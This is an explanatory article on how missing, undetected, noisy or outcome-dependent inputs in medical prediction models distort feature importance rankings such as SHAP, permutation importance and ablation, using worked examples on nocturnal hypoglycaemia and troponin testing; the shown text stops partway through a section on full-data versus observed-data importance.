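# Missing and Unreliable Inputs in Medical Prediction Models and Their Effect on Which Variables Appear to Matter

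## The inputs of medical prediction models and how importance is scored

A medical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a child can come off a ventilator, whether a stroke patient will leave hospital disabled, or whether blood sugar will fall too far tonight. Each piece of information it uses, such as age, a laboratory result or last night's sleep, is an input variable. Many current models combine hundreds of small decision trees, and nobody can tell by looking at them which inputs most affect the predictions. Researchers therefore compute an importance score for each input, which measures how much it contributes to the model's predictions or accuracy, and publish the inputs as a ranked list.

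Ranked lists of inputs are common. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that 56 of the surgical prediction studies it reviewed (29.5%) reported some way of explaining the model. Most of the 56 ranked the inputs, and 26 used a technique called SHAP. SHAP is by far the most popular technique of its type in medicine and cancer research, according to *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*.

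A ranking also depends on how the inputs were recorded, and medical inputs are recorded very unevenly. Everyone has an age on file, but a blood test has a result only if somebody ordered it, a meal is in the data only if the patient typed it in, and a bicycle ride only if a watch detected it. An input can rank low because it has little to do with the illness or because many of its values are missing.

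### A running example: low blood glucose tonight

People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from a pen or a pump, and taking too much for the food they eat and the energy they use lowers their blood glucose. *Beyond Glucose-Only Assessment* (2025) sets the threshold for a low at 70 mg/dL. Lows during sleep are the hardest to detect. In *Prediction of Nocturnal Hypoglycemia Following Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes*, Piersanti, Manes and colleagues (2026) cite trial data in which 55% of severe lows occurred at night.

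A hypothetical model runs at bedtime and uses three inputs to estimate the risk of a low before morning. A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the skin, takes a reading every five minutes. Meals are self-logged events: the patient types the grams of carbohydrate into an app. Exercise is a sensor-detected event, which a watch infers from movement and heart rate. The model includes exercise because a low can follow it 6 to 15 hours later, as Piersanti and colleagues note. *Predicting risk for nocturnal hypoglycemia after physical activity in children* describes real models of this kind, which used data from 13 children at a sports day camp, with lows on 18 of 66 nights. The best-known variant, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) that used glucose data alone, correctly classified 71.1% of the nights with a low and 75.8% of the nights without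 one.

Now suppose that today's exercise field holds a zero, or nothing at all. Four different histories could lie behind it.

A detection gap is a period or event that a device did not register, such as the time a watch spends on its charger. In *BrisT1D Dataset*, James, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) followed 24 young adults with type 1 diabetes for six months. Of the 3,614 days of watch data, 288 contain no steps, most likely because the watch was off the wrist.

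The watch can also record a zero when the patient wears it but spends the day on the sofa. That zero is a true measurement, and it is as useful to the model as a sixty.

A watch can also miss exercise that took place, and meals can go unrecorded too. In the BrisT1D data, a meal appears only when the participant uses the insulin pump's dose calculator, so sugar taken without insulin to treat low blood glucose is usually missing. The share of true events that a log or sensor captures is its detection rate. When this rate is low, a recorded event can still be reliable even though a missing record is not. James and colleagues found that the activities participants labelled by hand were accurate where they existed, but that some participants labelled unreliably. An empty field in those labels is therefore poor evidence that the participant rested, although a recorded run is good evidence that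 they ran.

Finally, the record may be wrong. Insulin pumps without an internet connection rely on the user to set the clock, so a meal can be recorded at the wrong hour. Fitbit watches record a background rate of calories burned even when nobody is wearing them. Coverage, the share of records with a real value for an input, would therefore look complete for calories even if nobody wore the watch for part of the time.

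### Why a value is missing

When a missing value is visibly blank in the data, statisticians classify it by what its probability of being missing depends on. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* gives the formal version of this classification. Let x stand for all the values, observed and unobserved, and m for the pattern of missing values.

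Values are *missing completely at random* when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the values, that is, when f(m | x) = f(m). This happens, for example, when a laboratory backlog causes some samples to be lost regardless of the patients' values.

Values are *missing at random*, a misleading name, when the chance that they are missing depends only on recorded data: f(m | x) = f(m | x observed). *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose height is missing, where the missingness is related to weight and sex, which are both recorded.

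Values are *missing not at random* when, even after accounting for the recorded data, their chance of being missing depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. In another example from Digitale and colleagues, a clinician who expects a patient's lactate to be normal does not order the test, so most of the missing results would have been normal. Missingness that carries information about the outcome in this way is called *informative missingness*.

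*Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* points out that the mechanism behind missing clinical data is seldom known and often mixed. Yet it also cites a review of 46 studies of methods for filling gaps in health records, in which 63% of the studies simulated data missing completely at random, the least realistic of the three mechanisms. The unlogged sugar in the diabetes example has a mixed mechanism. The glucose trace records the low that prompted the person to take sugar, which partly explains why the entry is missing. But the data don't show how many grams the person took or whether the amount seemed too small to be worth logging.

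The classification also applies only to values that are visibly blank, which is an important limitation for logs and wearables. If an app stores "no entry" as zero grams, the column has no gaps, and no method for missing data will correct the error.

### What goes into the blank

The simplest approach is to discard every record with a missing value. Digitale and colleagues report that this is still the most common approach in clinical prediction, although it introduces bias and loses data. The alternatives are to fill in the missing value (imputation) or to use a model that can handle missing values. For example, a watch might record 0, 60, 0 and 60 minutes of exercise on four evenings and no value on the fifth.

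| Method | What the model receives for the fifth evening | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with zero | 0 | No exercise took place |
| Mean imputation | 30 | A half-hour session, which this person never does |
| Random draw from observed values | 0 or 60, with equal chance | A typical evening, whatever else happened that day |
| Multiple imputation | Several guesses, say 60, 60 and 0, in separate copies of the data | Exercise is likely, given a steep fall in glucose |
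| Native missing-value handling | A blank | The model has its own rule for blanks |
| "Was missing" variable | A filled-in value plus a separate "yes" | The model can tell this evening from a measured one |

Filling missing values with zero is harmless for a count of events if nothing happened, but absurd for a heart rate. Gupta, Grensing and colleagues (2026) still found it in use in their review of work on predicting low glucose, in *A Proposed Paradigm for Imputing Missing Multi-Sensor Data in the Healthcare Domain*. Mean imputation shrinks the spread of an input and weakens its relationships with other inputs. Drawing recorded values at random keeps the spread. Gupta and colleagues also describe a refined version that draws only from values recorded within five minutes of the same time of day. This preserves the daily rhythm but still ignores most other information about the period with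 the missing value.

Multiple imputation uses a small model to predict each incomplete input from the others. It fills each gap with a plausible value drawn from the prediction, taking the prediction's uncertainty into account. Repeating this process produces several completed datasets. Digitale and colleagues made 30. The analyst then fits the prediction model to each dataset and averages the results.

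The models that handle missing values natively are mostly tree models. A decision tree splits patients by questions such as "more than 20 minutes of exercise?", which can't be answered for a patient whose value is missing. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) describes how the algorithm tries sending these patients left and then right during training, and keeps whichever direction gives better accuracy. For models without such a rule, adding a yes/no variable for "was missing" achieves something similar and gives missingness its own importance score.

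Gaps in repeated measurements are also often filled by carrying the last value forward. In a comparison by Digitale and colleagues, using intensive-care data for 886 children, this crude method reproduced deleted values best and generally led to better predictions than the other methods of filling them in. It suits a vital sign that nurses check every few hours, but makes little sense for events, because an event on one day doesn't mean it happened again the next. A method that makes predictions more accurate also may not improve the explanation of those predictions, which is calculated differently.

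### SHAP: dividing up one prediction

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, starts by splitting the difference between a single patient's predicted risk and the average into parts, one for each input. Each part is that input's SHAP value. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15% where the average is 10%. Age might add 2 percentage points, blood pressure might add 4 and current medication might subtract 1, which together make up the difference of 5.

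The rule for finding the parts comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. For input i out of p inputs it is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is the change in that prediction when i also becomes known. The first bracket weights these changes so that their sum is the average change over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

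Suppose a model predicts the risk of low blood sugar overnight from two inputs, exercise and dinner. The predicted risk is 4% on any night without exercise, 8% after exercise and a normal dinner, and 24% after exercise and a light dinner. Exercise and light dinners each occur on half of all nights, independently. With neither input known, the expected prediction is 10%. On a night with both exercise and a light dinner, learning of the exercise first raises the prediction to 16%, and then learning of the dinner raises it to 24%. In the other order, the dinner raises it from 10% to 14% and the exercise from 14% to 24%. Exercise therefore adds 6 points in one order and 10 in the other, and its SHAP value is the average, 8 points. Dinner adds 8 or 4 points, so its SHAP value is 6. The two values sum to 14 points, the difference between 10% and 24%.

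For a model that only adds things up, the formula collapses to something a reader can do by hand. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give it as

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

that is, the coefficient times the patient's distance from the mean. Let the risk rise by 0.2 points per minute of exercise, and let average exercise be 30 minutes. A 60-minute evening gets 0.2 × 30 = +6 points. An evening without exercise gets −6.

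These values are usually turned into one score per input by dropping the signs and averaging over patients. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method. Over four evenings with 0, 60, 0 and 60 minutes of exercise, exercise scores 6. If the same model has a coefficient of −0.1 per mg/dL for bedtime glucose, and the readings were 120, 140, 160 and 180, their distances from the mean are 30, 10, 10 and 30, and glucose scores 2. The score therefore depends on both how steeply the model responds to an input and how much that input's recorded values vary.

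Computing v(S) requires a prediction with some inputs unknown, so the software has to substitute values for them. It can draw these values either regardless of the known inputs or so that they fit them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. An input that SHAP treats as unknown is different from one that is missing from the patient's record. If, before training, somebody filled in a missing value with 30 minutes, SHAP treats that value as if it had been measured.

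### Permutation importance and ablation: counting lost accuracy

SHAP values in this form never compare a prediction with what happened. The two other common scores do. Permutation importance, which *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) traces to Leo Breiman's work of 2001, leaves the model as it is and shuffles one input among the patients:

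importance of i = error with input i shuffled − error with the data intact

In a four-night example, the watch recorded exercise on the first two nights and none on the other two, and lows followed only on the first two. A model that predicts a low whenever the watch recorded exercise is right on all four nights. Shuffling the exercise column to yes, no, yes, no makes the model right only on the first and last nights. Averaged over all six possible arrangements of the column, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so exercise has a permutation importance of 50 percentage points.

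Shuffling can create combinations that never occur, such as an hour's run on a day with no steps, and the importance score then partly reflects how the model behaves on those combinations. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. The model subtracts one input from an exact copy of that input, so it always predicts zero, and the outcome is noise unrelated to either. The model's average squared error is 1. Shuffling one of the copies raises the error to 3, so that input gets an importance score of 2 even though it has no relation to the outcome.

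Ablation removes the input and, in its stricter form, trains the model again without it. Ewald and colleagues call this leave-one-covariate-out, and *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) writes it as an average over the patients of a test set:

importance of i = error of the model retrained without i − error of the full model

On the same four nights, let bedtime glucose be 85, 150, 140 and 160. Without the exercise column, the retrained model has to find a cut-off for glucose, and no cut-off separates the first two nights from the rest. The best one gets three nights right. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and exercise scores 25 points where shuffling gave it 50, because glucose can stand in for part of what it told the model. (A real calculation would use nights that the model had not trained on.)

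If the patient also types every workout into the app, removing either the watch data or the typed entries alone makes the model's predictions no worse, so each scores zero. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that under ablation, two perfectly correlated inputs both look unimportant even when they have a lot of predictive power. The zero is correct for deciding whether to stop asking patients to type their workouts, but badly wrong as a measure of whether exercise matters.

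### What readers take a score to mean

People read a ranking in three ways, and the ways come apart even when every value is present and correct.

On one reading, a variable is important if the fitted model uses it to compute its output. Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 Americans to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When SHAP replaces unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, body mass index gets zero credit. This is correct if the question is about this model, because changing body mass index cannot change the output. Chen and colleagues call such an explanation true to the model.

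Importance can also refer to the information the data hold about the outcome, whichever model extracts it. When SHAP instead draws values that fit the known ones, body mass index does receive credit, because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other inputs. Scores computed this way are described as true to the data. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction between the predictive power that one model gets from an input and the power that the best possible model could get. When some values are missing, importance in this second sense can mean either what an input would be worth if everyone had been measured (full-data importance) or what it is worth as recorded (observed-data importance).

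None of the three scores measures what patients and doctors care about most, which is what matters in the body. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that these assumptions are rarely stated and even more rarely met. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a variable with a high SHAP value may be a stand-in for some unmeasured cause. They cite a well-known model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to suffer complications. The pattern was real, but it came from the aggressive care such patients receive. Some clinical papers now include a warning next to the figure. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, which ranks age, sex and high blood pressure as the top predictors of calcified coronary arteries, states that the ranking does not establish independent biological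 or causal effects.

In the main dataset of Piersanti and colleagues, all 49 children and adolescents did a supervised treadmill session in the late afternoon, and the model predicted low glucose that night from glucose readings alone. The most robust predictor was a measure of short-term glucose swings during the exercise. The study set out to examine exercise as a trigger, but exercise has no importance score because it would have had the same value for every participant.

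## Calculations that show how gaps and errors change importance scores

In the treadmill study, exercise had no importance score because its recorded value never changed. Poor recording can have a similar but milder effect, because unrecorded workouts and meals can change both the spread of an input's recorded values and the slope that the model learns. The calculations in this section use school algebra to find the size of the change in the importance score, which is the average absolute SHAP value. They assume a linear model and so many patients that chance has almost no effect.

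### Blanks filled with the mean

Vo and colleagues prove a theorem about the simplest case: a linear model with one input, whose values are missing completely at random. The analyst fills every blank, in both the training data and the test data, with the mean of the recorded training values. The SHAP value for test patient j is then

φⱼ = β′ (zⱼ − μ′)

where zⱼ is the patient's value after filling, μ′ is the mean of the filled training column and β′ is the slope that the model learns from that column. Filling a column with its own mean leaves the mean unchanged. A filled cell therefore equals μ′ exactly, the bracket is zero, and so is the SHAP value. For m test patients the score becomes

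score = (1/m) × Σ |φⱼ| over the patients with a recorded value

Patients with a blank add nothing to the sum but still count in m, so the score is the average among measured patients multiplied by the coverage. For the watch that recorded 0, 60, 0 and 60 minutes and then a blank, a slope of 0.2 gives SHAP values of −6, +6, −6, +6 and 0. Their average size is 4.8 points, which is 80% of the 6-point average for the four measured evenings alone.

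Missing values can reverse the ranking of two variables. Suppose a blood test moves the prediction by 1 unit on average among patients who have a result, but only 20% of patients have one. Pulse, which is unrelated to the blood test and recorded for everyone, moves the prediction by 0.5 units on average. Averaged over all patients, with missing results counted as zero, the blood test scores 0.2 and pulse scores 0.5. Pulse therefore ranks higher, even though the blood test moves the prediction twice as much on average among patients with both values. The two scores would be equal if 50% of patients had a blood test result.

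In a linear model, filling blanks with the mean gives them a SHAP value of zero whether or not the gaps are random. In the earlier lactate example, a blank suggests that the patient is at lower risk, but every blank still gets a SHAP value of zero.

Vo and colleagues also remark that gaps in the training data can raise an input's importance. The slope is the covariance of the input and the outcome (the average product of their distances from their means) divided by the input's variance (its average squared distance from its mean). Mean imputation shrinks the variance, which could make the slope steeper.

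But the covariance shrinks too. A filled record lies exactly at the mean, so it adds zero to both sums. If a random fraction c of the values is present, then in a large sample

β′ = c·Cov(x, y) / c·Var(x) = β

On the four measured evenings, the variance is 900 and the covariance with risk is 180, so the slope is 0.2. Including the evening filled in with the mean lowers the variance to 720 and the covariance to 144, which leaves the slope at 0.2. With a single input, mean imputation gives exactly the same slope as deleting the incomplete records.

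Random gaps in the training data therefore act like a smaller sample. At 20% coverage, the slope's standard error (its typical chance deviation) is about 2.2 times as large, the square root of 5. The slope in a given dataset can come out too steep or too shallow, which fits the formula Vo and colleagues derive for the effect of a single blank. The remark can therefore hold in a particular dataset, but it does not describe the general trend, except for inputs with no effect. The score ignores signs, so any chance slope for such an input counts as importance, and a noisier slope raises the score. Even then, if the test data have the same 20% coverage, the score falls to 0.2 × 2.2, or about 45%, of its value with complete data.

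Filling blanks with random draws from the recorded values doesn't restore the score to its full-data value. The draws vary as much as real values but have no relation to the outcome, so the variance stays the same while the covariance falls to c times its true value. The slope falls by the same factor, and the score again equals coverage times its full-data value. But filled cells now get SHAP values of their own, so a patient whose lactate nobody measured gets an explanation based on a randomly drawn lactate value.

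The theorem also fails for flexible models. A decision tree can split off the exact fill value and treat it as a separate category, and that category may get a large SHAP value. In experiments by Vo and colleagues, many blanks had large SHAP values in a tree model that received them unfilled.

### Missed events stored as "none"

Mean imputation can only fill in values that are marked as missing, but a watch that misses a workout records a zero. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, describe the same problem at a regional healthcare provider. Its records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, yet between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the hospital system was not informed. If the tested adults were typical of the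 region, the records captured roughly 45% to 53% of those who had been vaccinated.

The effect on a score is easiest to see with one input. Suppose an event occurs in 30% of records and adds 1 unit to an outcome that is otherwise zero, so the average outcome is 0.3. A watch detects each event with probability d and never reports an event that didn't happen.

When the watch records an event, the event certainly happened. The model predicts 1, and the SHAP value is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, just as it would be with perfect recording. A low detection rate only makes such records rarer: they make up 0.3d of the data. Since SHAP values in a linear model average zero over the training data, the negative values on the other records have the same total size as the positive ones. The score is therefore

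score = 2 × 0.3d × 0.7 = 0.42d

The importance score is 0.42 with perfect recording and 0.126 at a detection rate of 30%, so it equals its true value multiplied by the detection rate. For the vaccination records, the score would be about half its true value. The explanation of a single prediction can therefore be right whenever the event is recorded, even though the ranking places the event far too low.

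#### The same event from two sources

Now suppose the model receives the same event twice. The watch catches 30% of workouts and the patient's log catches 70%, and whether one source misses a workout has no bearing on whether the other does. The watch column then has a variance of 0.0819 and the log column 0.1659. Their covariance with each other is 0.0441, and their covariances with the outcome are 0.063 and 0.147. The best-fitting coefficients, a for the watch and b for the log, solve

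0.0819a + 0.0441b = 0.063

0.0441a + 0.1659b = 0.147

The solution is a = 0.34 and b = 0.80, where the true effect is 1. Multiplying each coefficient by the average distance of its column's values from their mean (0.164 and 0.332) gives scores of 0.056 for the watch and 0.264 for the log. The log looks 4.7 times as important as the watch, although both record the same workouts.

The gap between the scores is wider than the gap between the detection rates because the watch adds information only about workouts that the log missed. In general, each source's coefficient is proportional to the share of events that the other source misses, so a small difference between two good sources can have a large effect on their scores. If the log caught 95% of workouts and the watch 90%, the log would still score about twice as high.

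Other scores give other ratios from the same data:

| Score | Watch (catches 30%) | Log (catches 70%) | Log ÷ watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP score, one source at a time | 0.126 | 0.294 | 2.3 |
| SHAP score, both in a linear model | 0.056 | 0.264 | 4.7 |
| SHAP score, both in a flexible model | 0.086 | 0.254 | 3.0 |
| Ablation: loss of explained variation | 3.9 points | 42.8 points | 11 |

The flexible model in the table learns the correct rule, that a workout took place if either source reports one. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The model's SHAP values come from the version of the method that replaces unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. Ablation gives the widest gap because it measures only what an input adds beyond the others. Shapley importance spreads credit for shared information across redundant inputs, as *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation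 Models* (2026) notes.

If both sources caught the same share of workouts, they would tie. A model built from boosted trees, which are small trees added one after another to correct earlier errors, would then choose between them almost arbitrarily. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), changing the random seed can swap the ranks of correlated inputs with little effect on accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. An analyst can spot this instability by retraining the model a few times. When detection rates differ, the better-recorded source ranks first nearly every time, so the analyst no longer gets that warning.

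#### When the detection rates change

Suppose a software update raises the watch's detection rate to 70%, while the patient gets tired of typing and logs only 30% of workouts. In a retrained linear model, the two importance scores swap. The watch's score is now 4.7 times the log's, even though nothing about exercise or the patient's body has changed.

Zhou and colleagues call a change of this kind missingness shift and analyse nearly the same example, with a bell-shaped signal centred on zero instead of a yes/no event. At detection rates of 30% and 70%, their formula gives coefficients of 0.38 and 0.89. They also show that as one source approaches complete detection and the other approaches none, the model puts all its weight on the first. If the detection rates then swap and nobody retrains the model, its predictions become no better than always guessing the average outcome.

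In the simulation with detection rates of 10% and 90%, after the swap the linear model did worse than guessing the average. Boosted trees trained before the swap did as well as trees trained on the new data, probably because the earlier trees had learned that a report from either source was enough. A flexible model can therefore stay accurate after a change that reverses its importance ranking.

Data from a single source aren't enough to determine its detection rate. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an event that occurs in 50% of records and goes undetected half the time looks the same in the data as an event that occurs in 25% of records and is always detected. A second source can help. If a watch and a workout log miss workouts independently and report no false ones, the watch's detection rate is the share of logged workouts that it also detected.

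#### False detections and uneven misses

A watch may also record a bumpy bus ride as exercise. The false-alarm rate is the share of records without an event in which the watch reports one. For a single yes/no input, the score is then the true score multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the score is 60% of its true value.

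False alarms do more damage to the explanations of individual predictions, especially for rare events. Suppose someone works out on 20 of 1,000 evenings. The watch detects 14 of these workouts but also reports one on 49 of the other 980 evenings, so only 14 of its 63 reports are correct. A reported workout then gets a SHAP value of about 0.2, instead of the 0.98 that a real workout should get. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* similarly concludes that false entries in vaccination records matter most when few people are vaccinated, and missed entries when many are.

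A simulation in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* measured how far different errors in recorded infections shifted the odds ratio, a standard measure of association. Missed infections alone shifted it by at most 3% in the typical run, if the misses were equally common among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. When 1% of uninfected people also tested positive, the shift was between 8% and 38%.

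The simple rule also fails when the chance of missing an event depends on its size. Suppose half of all workouts are long, with an effect of 1.5, and half are short, with an effect of 0.5. The watch detects 60% of the long ones and none of the short ones. Its overall detection rate is still 30%, but a recorded workout now has a SHAP value of 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. The score is 0.216, which is about half the true score rather than 30% of it. This is closer to the truth, but the model now overstates the effect of an average workout.

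### Noise moves credit to correlated inputs

Many inputs are recorded but slightly wrong, such as a guess at the carbohydrate in a restaurant meal. In the standard model of such errors, the recorded value is the true value plus random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to anything else. An input's reliability is the share of the variance in its recorded values that comes from differences in the true values.

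Noise in a lone input flattens its slope. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, trace the result to a formula that Charles Spearman derived more than a century ago. Rutter, Millard and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring regression dilution bias using repeat measurements of 2858 variables*, use its common name, regression dilution bias, and correct for it by dividing the slope by the reliability:

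observed slope = reliability × true slope

At a reliability of 0.5, the slope is half its true value. The SHAP score falls less, to about 71% of its error-free value (the square root of the reliability), because noise also spreads out the recorded values.

With two correlated inputs, some of the lost credit goes to the other one. Let the outcome depend only on x1, which might be how hard a person exercised. Another input, x2, is the time they spent away from home. It has no effect of its own, but it has a correlation of 0.6 with x1, and a phone records it perfectly. If x1 has reliability r and ρ is the correlation, a linear model gives them the standardised weights

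weight of x1 = (1 − ρ²)√r / (1 − ρ²r)

weight of x2 = ρ(1 − r) / (1 − ρ²r)

A standardised weight is the change in the prediction, in standard deviations of the outcome, when the recorded input rises by one standard deviation. For inputs with bell-shaped distributions, SHAP scores are proportional to these weights, so they rank the inputs in the same order. The formulas assume that x1 completely determines the outcome. Other causes, if unrelated to both inputs, would shrink both weights by the same factor.

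| Reliability of x1 | Weight of x1 (the cause) | Weight of x2 (no effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

At a reliability of 0.25, the inert input, time away from home, ranks first. The ranking switches at a reliability of 0.36, where recorded exertion has a correlation of 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with true exertion, the same as time away from home. Below 0.36, time away from home is the better predictor of how hard the person exercised, so the model correctly gives it more weight. The ranking shows which column is the best stand-in for the cause, which may not be the column named after it.

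Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same problem with ice cream. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. In their simulated data for 120 days, the link between sales and deaths vanished after they adjusted for the recorded temperature. When they adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, a partial correlation of 0.33 remained. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, this false link was statistically significant in 92% of runs. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the false link more precise.

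When only the true cause is measured with noise, the false association grows steadily as the reliability of that measurement falls, as in the table. Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that such false findings are most common at moderate reliability, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this pattern arises because their analysis gave both inputs the same reliability. The ranking depends heavily on the relative quality of the two measurements. If exertion and time away from home both had a reliability of 0.25, their weights would be 0.47 and 0.23, and exertion, the true cause, would rank first again.

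Real medical inputs differ in reliability by at least this much. Rutter and colleagues compared repeat measurements from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Body mass index had a reliability of 0.93 and smoking history 0.85, while C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, had 0.29. Diet measures, which participants reported online for the previous 24 hours, had a median reliability of 0.35. Months or years passed between measurements, so these figures count real changes in a person as noise, which makes them more suitable for studying someone's usual diet than for predicting what will happen tonight.

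Suppose that a person's usual intake of some nutrient affects an outcome, and that body mass index has a correlation of 0.6 with that intake but no effect on the outcome. With reliabilities of 0.35 for the nutrient and 0.93 for body mass index, the two would appear almost equally important. But a correlation of 0.6 is high for diet and body mass index, and with a weaker one the nutrient would appear more important. The shift in apparent importance from one variable to another can also be too small to notice. When Rutter and colleagues estimated how three blood measurements relate to mortality, correcting for noise in them strengthened all three associations. Also correcting for noise in body mass index and smoking history made no difference, as expected given how reliable both were.

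Missing values also shift importance from x1 to x2. If x1 is perfectly accurate but available for only 20% of patients, and the blanks are filled with the mean, the model gives x1 a slope of 0.69 and x2 a slope of 0.52. After x1's score is reduced for its low coverage, the scores are in the ratio of 0.14 to 0.52, so x2, which has no effect on the outcome, looks almost four times as important as x1, which does. The theorem's simple rule, coverage times full-data importance, predicts 0.20 for x1 and zero for x2. The rule understates the problem whenever the incomplete input is correlated with a well-recorded one.

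The direction of the error is harder to predict when both inputs have real effects. In examples with cardiovascular risk factors, *Random measurement error* found that noise could weaken an association, exaggerate it or leave it unchanged. The direction of the error could reverse depending on whether the two inputs rose together or moved in opposite directions. Even the simple law for one input describes an average over many datasets, so chance can still produce an overestimate in any particular study, as van Smeden and colleagues stress. Many medical models use logistic regression to predict a yes/no outcome, and *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that the dilution formula then holds only approximately, for modest effects or small errors.

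A flexible model doesn't solve the problem either. Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* that when a single input is noisy, the noise blurs curves and thresholds, so the fitted relationship tends to look straighter than the real one. If risk rises only above a certain level of air pollution, noisy pollution readings make it appear to rise gradually, which hides the threshold that a tree model would have been good at finding. Tree models can also give high importance scores to the wrong inputs when there is no noise. In simulations for *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), inputs with no effect got the highest scores on a common tree-based measure when some inputs were more strongly correlated than others.

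### Logging that depends on the outcome

In the examples so far, whether a source records an event has been unrelated to what happens afterwards. This is often untrue of self-logged events. Suppose an evening walk has no effect on blood glucose. Walks take place on 300 of 1,000 nights, and lows follow on 200 of the 1,000, at the same 20% rate with or without a walk. So 60 walks are followed by a low and 240 are not.

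The patient logs 80% of the walks followed by a low, perhaps because the low wakes them at night and they open the app to find out why. They log only 30% of the other walks. The log therefore contains 48 walks that were followed by a low and 72 walks that were not.

| | Low follows | No low | Risk of a low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk in the log | 48 | 72 | 40% |
| No walk in the log | 152 | 728 | 17% |

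In a model trained on these records, a walk more than doubles the predicted risk and has a SHAP score of 4.8 percentage points. With a watch that detects 30% of events, an equally common real cause would have to raise the risk from about 9% to about 47% to get the same score.

Permutation importance and ablation don't expose the error, because the log does predict lows in the stored data, and shuffling or removing it makes the risk estimates worse. When the model runs at bedtime, however, any walk in the log was entered before anyone knew whether a low would occur that night. The entry therefore doesn't help predict the risk, but the model still adds 23 points to its risk estimate.

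The error can also be reversed, so that a walk appears to protect against lows. If a low leaves the patient too unwell to type, and the two logging rates are swapped, the risk of a low is 9% when a walk is logged and 23% when none is.

Epidemiologists call the first pattern recall bias. A European Food Safety Authority panel, in *Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, describes it in studies that compare people with and without a disease. Those with the disease may be more likely to remember an earlier exposure, which makes the exposure look more harmful than it is.

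Entering every event before the outcome would prevent the 3 a.m. entries, but logging could still be linked to risk. Van Smeden and colleagues note that people with a strong family history of a disease may remember it more accurately and are also more likely to develop the disease. Something similar could happen with the walks. Suppose half the patients have lows on 30% of nights and, because they are worried, log 80% of their walks at the time. The other half have lows on 10% of nights and log 30% of their walks. The risk is then about 25% on nights with a logged walk and 19% on the rest. This difference would remain at bedtime because a logged walk is a sign of a worried, high-risk patient, and telling that patient to skip the walk would not prevent a low.

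## The two questions an importance score can answer when data are missing

Someone building an alarm for the patients in the last example can use the logged walk's high score as it stands, but the score will mislead someone studying exercise. *Feature Importance Metrics in the Presence of Missing Data* (von Kleist, Wendland and colleagues, 2025) formally defines these two uses and shows that they need different calculations.

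### Three people interested in one blood test

Their example is troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Hospitals test for it when they suspect a heart attack, which leaves many patients without a result.

A biomedical researcher with old hospital records wants to know how closely troponin is tied to heart attacks, regardless of the hospital's rules for who got tested. The researcher needs full-data importance, which is the importance troponin would have if the hospital had tested everyone.

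An engineer is training a model on the same records for a hospital where doctors will continue to test only some patients. The engineer needs to know the observed-data importance of troponin, which is how much the troponin column helps the model with its blanks left in.

Neither kind of importance can be used to tell whether predictions would improve if doctors ordered more troponin tests. The analyst who looks after the running model wants to know this because the tests take time and money.

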